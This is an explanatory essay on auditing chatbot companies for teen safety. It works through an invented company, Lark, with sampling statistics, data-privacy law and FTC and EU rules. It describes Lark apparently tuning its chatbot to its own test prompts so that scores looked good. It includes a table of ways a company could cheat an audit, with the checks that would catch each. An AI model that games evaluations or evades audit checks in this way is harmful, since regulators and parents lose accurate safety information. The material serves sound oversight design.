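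METR (2026) describes an existing system that sorts information into six confidentiality levels. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. For a chatbot audit, the safest approach is probably to leave teenagers' conversations on the company's computers and let the auditors take away only counts and their own notes.

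Delay is also a fair concern, because a company that updates its chatbot every week cannot wait eleven weeks for each approval. Brundage and colleagues propose occasional deep reviews of things that change slowly, such as management, and automated monitoring of things that change fast. A major release or a serious incident would trigger an extra review. Lark could then fix a faulty filter overnight without approval, but adding a romantic persona to teenagers' accounts would trigger another review.

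Redaction need not take long either. METR published its assessment a week after its work at Anthropic ended.

### The FTC's interest in METR

CBS News reported on 30 September that the FTC planned to request information from METR for its investigation of AI companies, according to *FTC probe into OpenAI and Anthropic could force executives to testify* (Constantin, 2026). Two weeks later the FTC sent its demands to OpenAI and Anthropic, and Curi's unnamed source expected it to send demands to outside organisations afterwards. No demand to METR appears to have become public.

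An evaluator may hold notes of candid interviews and its own analysis of a company's data, neither of which the FTC could get by asking the company for existing documents. METR had also compared Anthropic's public and private writing. FTC lawyers look for differences between the two in deception cases, although "not yet by a factor of 2" would be a weak basis for such a case.

Companies may stop inviting evaluators in if regulators can use what the evaluators learn against them. Suppose Lark voluntarily opens its logs to an auditor, and an engineer tells the auditor in an interview that the filter for teenagers is "a joke". The FTC obtains the auditor's notes and sues. The next year, Lark's lawyers might offer the auditor a prepared summary or cancel the audit, and the engineer would be more careful about what she said. Other companies would become more cautious too, even if they had never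 been sued.

METR thinks disclosure in general could similarly encourage developers to avoid discovering risks, according to PulseAugur's automated summary of one of METR's notes. The note proposes sharing some information only with government bodies, outside researchers or trusted intermediaries.

But a company that shows an auditor its chatbot is harming children should not be able to keep that from the regulator. Otherwise, it could advertise the audit while hiding the result. Refusing the auditor would also protect Lark less than its lawyers might hope, because the FTC can demand the logs from Lark directly. On child safety, this argument seems stronger than the concern about scaring companies away, which is mainly a reason to make audits compulsory. Meta, for example, cannot cancel its privacy assessment to keep the assessor's documents from the FTC.

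Where audits remain voluntary, US hospital law offers a possible compromise. Under the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, hospitals can report errors confidentially to specialist organisations. Patients who sue generally cannot obtain those reports, but they can still get their medical records. A similar rule for chatbots could protect the auditor's interview notes while still letting the FTC obtain Lark's logs, test results and records of its launch decisions. The rule would also need to require the auditor to tell the regulator promptly about a serious danger to children, even if Lark objected.

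## An audit of a teen chatbot, worked through

Teenagers now have 10 million conversations a month with the chatbot made by Lark, the invented company. Lark promises parents on its website that fewer than 0.1% of these conversations contain sexual content from the chatbot. Suppose a regulator orders an audit of that claim for October 2026 and gives the auditors access to Lark's records, staff and systems. The figures about Lark are also invented, but the procedure comes from real audit rules.

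Lark's records may be incomplete, and its auditors don't have time to check all of them. Accountants have long dealt with both problems. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for auditing listed companies. Its *AS 2315* covers sampling, and its *AS 1105* covers evidence. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) governs the yearly audits of very large platforms, including chat functions built on language models.

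### What the claim means

Before they see any data, the auditors agree on definitions with the regulator:

- A teenager is anyone whose account has a registered age of 13 to 17.
- A conversation is a run of messages with no gap longer than 30 minutes.
- Sexual content is any reply that describes a sexual act or flirts with the user. A factual answer about contraception does not count.
- Only the chatbot's replies count, whatever the user wrote.

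The claim then has a clear limit. It is true if fewer than 10,000 of October's conversations contain such a reply.

The EU's rules are weak on this point because auditors must base their criteria on the company's own benchmarks. If the company meets a benchmark that the auditors consider poor, they must still give a positive conclusion and can only add comments. PwC similarly measured Facebook against the company's own description. To avoid this problem, the regulator approves the definitions in this audit.

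### Matching releases to test reports

Lark gives the auditors a folder of 24 test reports from the past year. Reading all 24 would not tell them whether Lark had released anything without testing it. The PCAOB likewise says that an auditor cannot find entries missing from a company's accounts by sampling the recorded ones. To find sales that a company left out of its books, for example, the auditor starts from the shipping documents.

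A chatbot's equivalent of a shipping document is an entry in the deployment system, which automatically records every change sent to users. The system lists 31 changes that affected teenagers. Seven have no test report: four new system prompts, two filter changes and a persona that staff had called a "marketing test". Lark has no evidence that these seven releases were safe, though the missing reports don't prove that they harmed anyone.

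The auditors also match in the other direction and find two more reports, in an engineer's files, for versions that Lark never released. These are useful because they show what Lark considered bad enough to stop a release.

### From the test to the settings in use

Next the auditors choose 10 of the 24 tested releases, the three with the worst results and seven picked at random. For each release, they compare the test report with the launch decision and with the settings on teenagers' accounts a week later.

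The records match for eight of the ten releases. In one of the other two, Lark had tested the chatbot with an instruction never to flirt with teenagers, but an engineer deleted the instruction two days after launch because it made the chatbot sound cold. The Vice President of Product approved the other release four days after it went out.

Both problem releases are among the seven chosen at random, a rate of 29%. The three worst releases don't count towards this rate because, under the PCAOB's evidence standard, auditors cannot project results from hand-picked items to the rest. Seven releases are too few for a precise figure, but 29% is well above the 5% or less that the PCAOB's sampling standard gives as a reasonable limit when an auditor wants to rely heavily on a control. The auditors therefore trace the remaining 14 releases as well.

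### Repeating the tests

Lark's latest test for sexual content found 20 forbidden answers to 1,000 prompts, a failure rate of 2%. The auditors send the same prompts to the live product from accounts registered to 15-year-olds and get 21 forbidden answers. They then send 1,000 prompts of their own, written with child psychologists, and get 74.

The difference is too large to plausibly be chance. The auditors' prompts may be harder, or Lark may have adjusted the chatbot to its own list until the score looked good. To find out, the auditors run both sets of prompts on a version of the chatbot that predates Lark's list. It fails about 8% of the time on each, so the two sets are about equally hard and Lark's improvement is mostly limited to its own prompts. Brundage and colleagues want audit criteria protected against this kind of gaming, so the auditors keep their prompts secret.

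The tests show that Lark's reports make the chatbot look safer than it is. But the tests can't show whether the claim is true, because a failure rate on hostile prompts doesn't measure how often the chatbot gives sexual replies in ordinary conversations.

### Counting the sexual replies

Lark's filter scans each conversation after it ends and flags those that seem sexual. In October it flagged 20,000. The auditors sample flagged and unflagged conversations separately because violations are common among the flagged ones and rare among the rest.

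| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations in October | 20,000 | 9,980,000 | 10,000,000 |
| Conversations the auditors read | 500 | 20,000 | 20,500 |
| Violations they found | 400 | 4 | 404 |
| Estimated violations in October | 16,000 | 1,996 | about 18,000 |
| 95% range | 15,200 to 16,700 | 540 to 5,100 | 15,700 to 21,800 |

Of the 500 flagged conversations in the sample, 80% are violations, which gives an estimated 16,000 violations among October's 20,000 flagged conversations. Each unflagged conversation in the sample represents 499 of the month's unflagged conversations (9,980,000 divided by 20,000), so the four violations found there become 1,996. The total is about 18,000 violations, or 0.18% of all conversations, so Lark's claim fails.

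The estimate for the unflagged conversations is uncertain because it depends on only four cases. Across many samples of 20,000, the average number of violations could plausibly be anywhere from 1.1 to 10.2. Multiplying by 499 gives roughly 540 to 5,100 missed conversations. The table's total adds the low ends together and the high ends together, which makes its range slightly wider than necessary. Even so, the whole range, 0.16% to 0.22%, is well above Lark's limit.

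The flagged conversations alone were enough to disprove the claim, but reading the unflagged ones also shows what share of violations the filter catches. It caught 16,000 of about 18,000, or about 89%, though the true rate could be from about 76% to 97%.

Separating the groups also saves work. A single random draw of 20,500 conversations would contain only about 37 violations, and the margin of error on the total would be nearly three times as wide.

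Two people grade each conversation separately, and the auditors mix in some conversations whose correct grade they already know. These checks help reveal reviewers' mistakes, which a larger sample would not correct.

Missing records can matter even more. Suppose 30 of the 20,000 unflagged conversations had disappeared from Lark's system. Under the PCAOB's sampling standard, auditors should consider the result if every missing item were bad. The four violations would then become 34, the estimate of missed conversations would rise to about 17,000, and the total would reach 0.33%. Lark fails either way, but if it had claimed "under 0.25%", the auditors would have needed to find those 30 conversations to reach a conclusion.

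### When a sample contains no violations

Lark's own staff had once read 500 random conversations and found no sexual replies, which seemed to support the claim. If the true share of violations is *p*, the chance that one random conversation is clean is 1 − *p*, and the chance that *n* of them are all clean is (1 − *p*) raised to the power *n*. For small *p*, this falls to 5% when *n* × *p* is about 3. If *p* were larger than about 3/*n*, a clean sample would have less than a 5% chance, so the rule of thumb puts the 95% upper limit at about 3/*n*.

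For Lark's 500 conversations, that limit is 0.6%, six times what it promised. At the true share of 0.18%, a sample of 500 would contain no violations about 41% of the time. Lark would have needed a sample of 3,000 conversations with no violations to support its claim.

The rule also applies to subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes for drug side effects in different age groups. If 1,500 of the unflagged conversations came from 13-year-olds and none was a violation, the upper limit for that group would be 0.2%, so the auditors could not promise parents of 13-year-olds that fewer than one in a thousand of the group's unflagged conversations are violations.

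When a study reports no harm, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for it. Lark's staff had read only the first ten messages of each conversation, so even the 0.6% limit applies only to those messages.

Samples have to be larger still when the true rate is close to the limit. *How many to sample?*, a paper on monitoring animal welfare, calculates that if a problem affects 1% of animals, inspectors need a sample of 13,891 to get an expected upper limit of 1.15% with 95% confidence, and 29,799 to lower it to 1.10%.

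### Reading teenagers' chats lawfully

Reviewers have to read 20,500 conversations, some of which contain things a 14-year-old has told nobody else. News organisations' copyright case against OpenAI offers a precedent. In January 2026 a federal court upheld an order making OpenAI hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations, according to the National Law Review's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026). The court relied on three safeguards: the sample was a small part of the tens of billions of logs OpenAI keeps, OpenAI would remove identifying details, and a protective order limited how the other side could use the logs.

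OpenAI had offered to search the logs itself and hand over only the relevant conversations, but the court rejected the offer. If it had accepted, the publishers could not have checked whether the search was complete. Lark's auditors draw their own sample for the same reason, and the EU's rules bar the company from interfering in their choice of sample.

Techdirt's *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats* (2025) objected that nobody had asked or notified the users, and doubted that anonymisation would protect them. The second concern is serious with free text, because a girl who writes that she captains the swimming team and that her father is the mayor can still be identified after software deletes her name and phone number.

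As further protection, Lark's auditors work at Lark's offices, on computers that cannot copy or send files. They see the chatbot's replies and only as much of the teenager's side as they need to grade the replies, and they leave with counts and notes. Two people spend two minutes each on every conversation, so the reading takes about 1,370 hours, or a little over four weeks for eight reviewers. If a reviewer finds a child in danger, she gives the conversation's code to a Lark safety worker, who can look up the account.

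In the United States, several laws could apply:

- **Children under 13.** The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act generally requires a parent's consent before a service collects a young child's data. It allows sharing with a firm that helps the service comply with the law and uses the data for nothing else, which probably covers an auditor. The sample may well include children who lied about their age.
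- **Private communications.** The Stored Communications Act restricts the disclosure of users' electronic communications. On 3 December 2026, in lawsuits over the Tumbler Ridge shooting, a federal judge in California found that OpenAI had not shown that this law applies to ChatGPT, according to CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). Another court could disagree, so Lark would be wise to get users' consent.
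- **Deception.** Lark could break consumer protection law if it promised users privacy and then let outsiders read their chats. Two ChatGPT users have sued OpenAI, alleging that it misled them because "strangers" at other companies review millions of conversations (Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*). In an earlier privacy suit, OpenAI argued that its terms expressly tell users it may disclose their prompts to third parties, MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026) reports.

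A short in-app notice that auditors may read chats with names removed would be fairer to a 14-year-old than a clause in the terms of use.

In the EU, Lark needs a lawful basis under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and chats about sex or health need extra justification. An audit required by the Digital Services Act is fairly easy to justify, because the European Commission's rules oblige the platform to give auditors the personal data they need. A voluntary audit is harder to justify, since Lark would have to show that its interest in the audit outweighs the teenagers' interest in privacy, and the GDPR gives children particular protection.

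The GDPR still applies to chats with the names removed as long as Lark can link them to accounts. Lark must tell users who may receive their data. Constantin (2026), in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*, notes that Europe's top court placed this duty on the company that collects the data. Before the auditors begin, Lark should also write a data protection impact assessment, as Snap had to do for My AI.

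### Incidents the log should contain

The auditors next check Lark's incident log against 40 cases they collected from court filings, complaints to regulators, news reports and parents' emails. Nine are missing from the log. Customer support had closed four of them as "account questions", Lark's lawyers had kept three in their own files, and nobody can explain the other two.

The log is therefore incomplete, but the auditors cannot conclude that it lacks 9 of every 40 incidents, because their cases all involved someone who complained or sued. Lark has probably missed a larger share of the incidents that teenagers never mentioned to anyone.

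Court files may soon make this test easier. The judge in the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits ordered the release on 8 December of the killer's conversations with ChatGPT, except those on weapons and explosives. According to CP24, the judge wrote that a central issue was how ChatGPT had responded to someone who identified herself as a minor, including its alleged responses to requests for violent sexual fantasies. An auditor could look for each of those replies in OpenAI's incident records.

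### What the moderators know

Lark's head of safety tells the auditors that moderators review every flagged conversation. Two moderators say they get through about half. Under the PCAOB's evidence standard, auditors cannot rely on interviews alone and must resolve contradictions, so they check the moderation queue. Moderators reviewed 10,000 of the 20,000 flagged conversations in October and confirmed 8,000 violations.

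That explains the claim on the website. Lark had divided 8,000 by 10 million, got 0.08%, and reported it as "under 0.1%". It had counted only the violations its staff had time to confirm. The auditors then ask who approved the wording and whether that person knew about the backlog.

### How Lark could cheat

A company that wanted to pass could interfere at every step:

| Step | What Lark could do | What would catch it |
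|---|---|---|
| Definitions | Cut each conversation into five, so that 18,000 violations become 0.036% of 50 million | Definitions agreed before anyone sees the data |
| Release list | Leave some changes off the list | Auditors export the list themselves and look for gaps in the numbering |
| Tracing | Backdate an approval | The edit history of the original file |
| Repeated tests | Give the auditors' accounts a stricter filter | Other accounts, opened without telling Lark |
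| Sampling | Set the filter to flag only the 5,000 most obvious cases | The sample of unflagged conversations, which would contain about 26 violations instead of 4 |
| Conversation logs | Delete the worst chats | Comparing the number of logged conversations with server traffic |
| Incident log | Settle with a family and record nothing | Lark's records of settlement payments |
| Interviews | Choose and coach the staff | Auditors pick names from the deployment system, and include contractors and former employees |

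Misleading definitions are easy to miss because the numbers based on them are all true. In its 2025 order, the FTC asked each company how it defines a chat session, so that FTC staff could compare the answer with the definition behind a public claim.

Deletion is the hardest trick to deal with, because a deleted chat cannot turn up in a sample. News publishers suing OpenAI accused it in July 2026 of deleting ChatGPT logs and hiding for two years that it had tools to search them, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. The publishers were asking a judge to penalise OpenAI, and their accusation is not proof. For Lark, the regulator can reduce the risk by ordering the company to keep its chats before October begins. Server traffic would then reveal a large gap, though probably not the loss of a few dozen chats.

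### The opinion and its limits

Under the EU's rules, auditors need "a high but not absolute level of assurance" before they conclude that a company has complied or failed. If they can't reach it, they must explain why. Lark's auditors could write:

> In October 2026, about 0.18% of conversations on accounts registered to 13-to-17-year-olds contained sexual content from the chatbot (95% range: 0.16% to 0.22%). Lark's claim of less than 0.1% was false. Lark has no test records for seven of the year's 31 releases, so we cannot say whether it tested them. We did not examine conversations of teenagers who registered as adults.

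This audit, which is roughly at the second of the four assurance levels, also can't rule out deliberate deception. The opinion covers only October, and the 0.18% figure may no longer hold if Lark changes its model or filter.

Lark could make the claim true by having its filter check each reply before the teenager sees it and block what it now flags afterwards. Only the violations the filter misses would remain, in about 2,000 conversations a month (0.02%) and probably no more than 5,100. The filter would also interrupt about 4,000 harmless conversations each month, including some in which a teenager was asking about contraception. The auditors would have to draw a new sample to check that the filter worked as well on single replies as on whole conversations.
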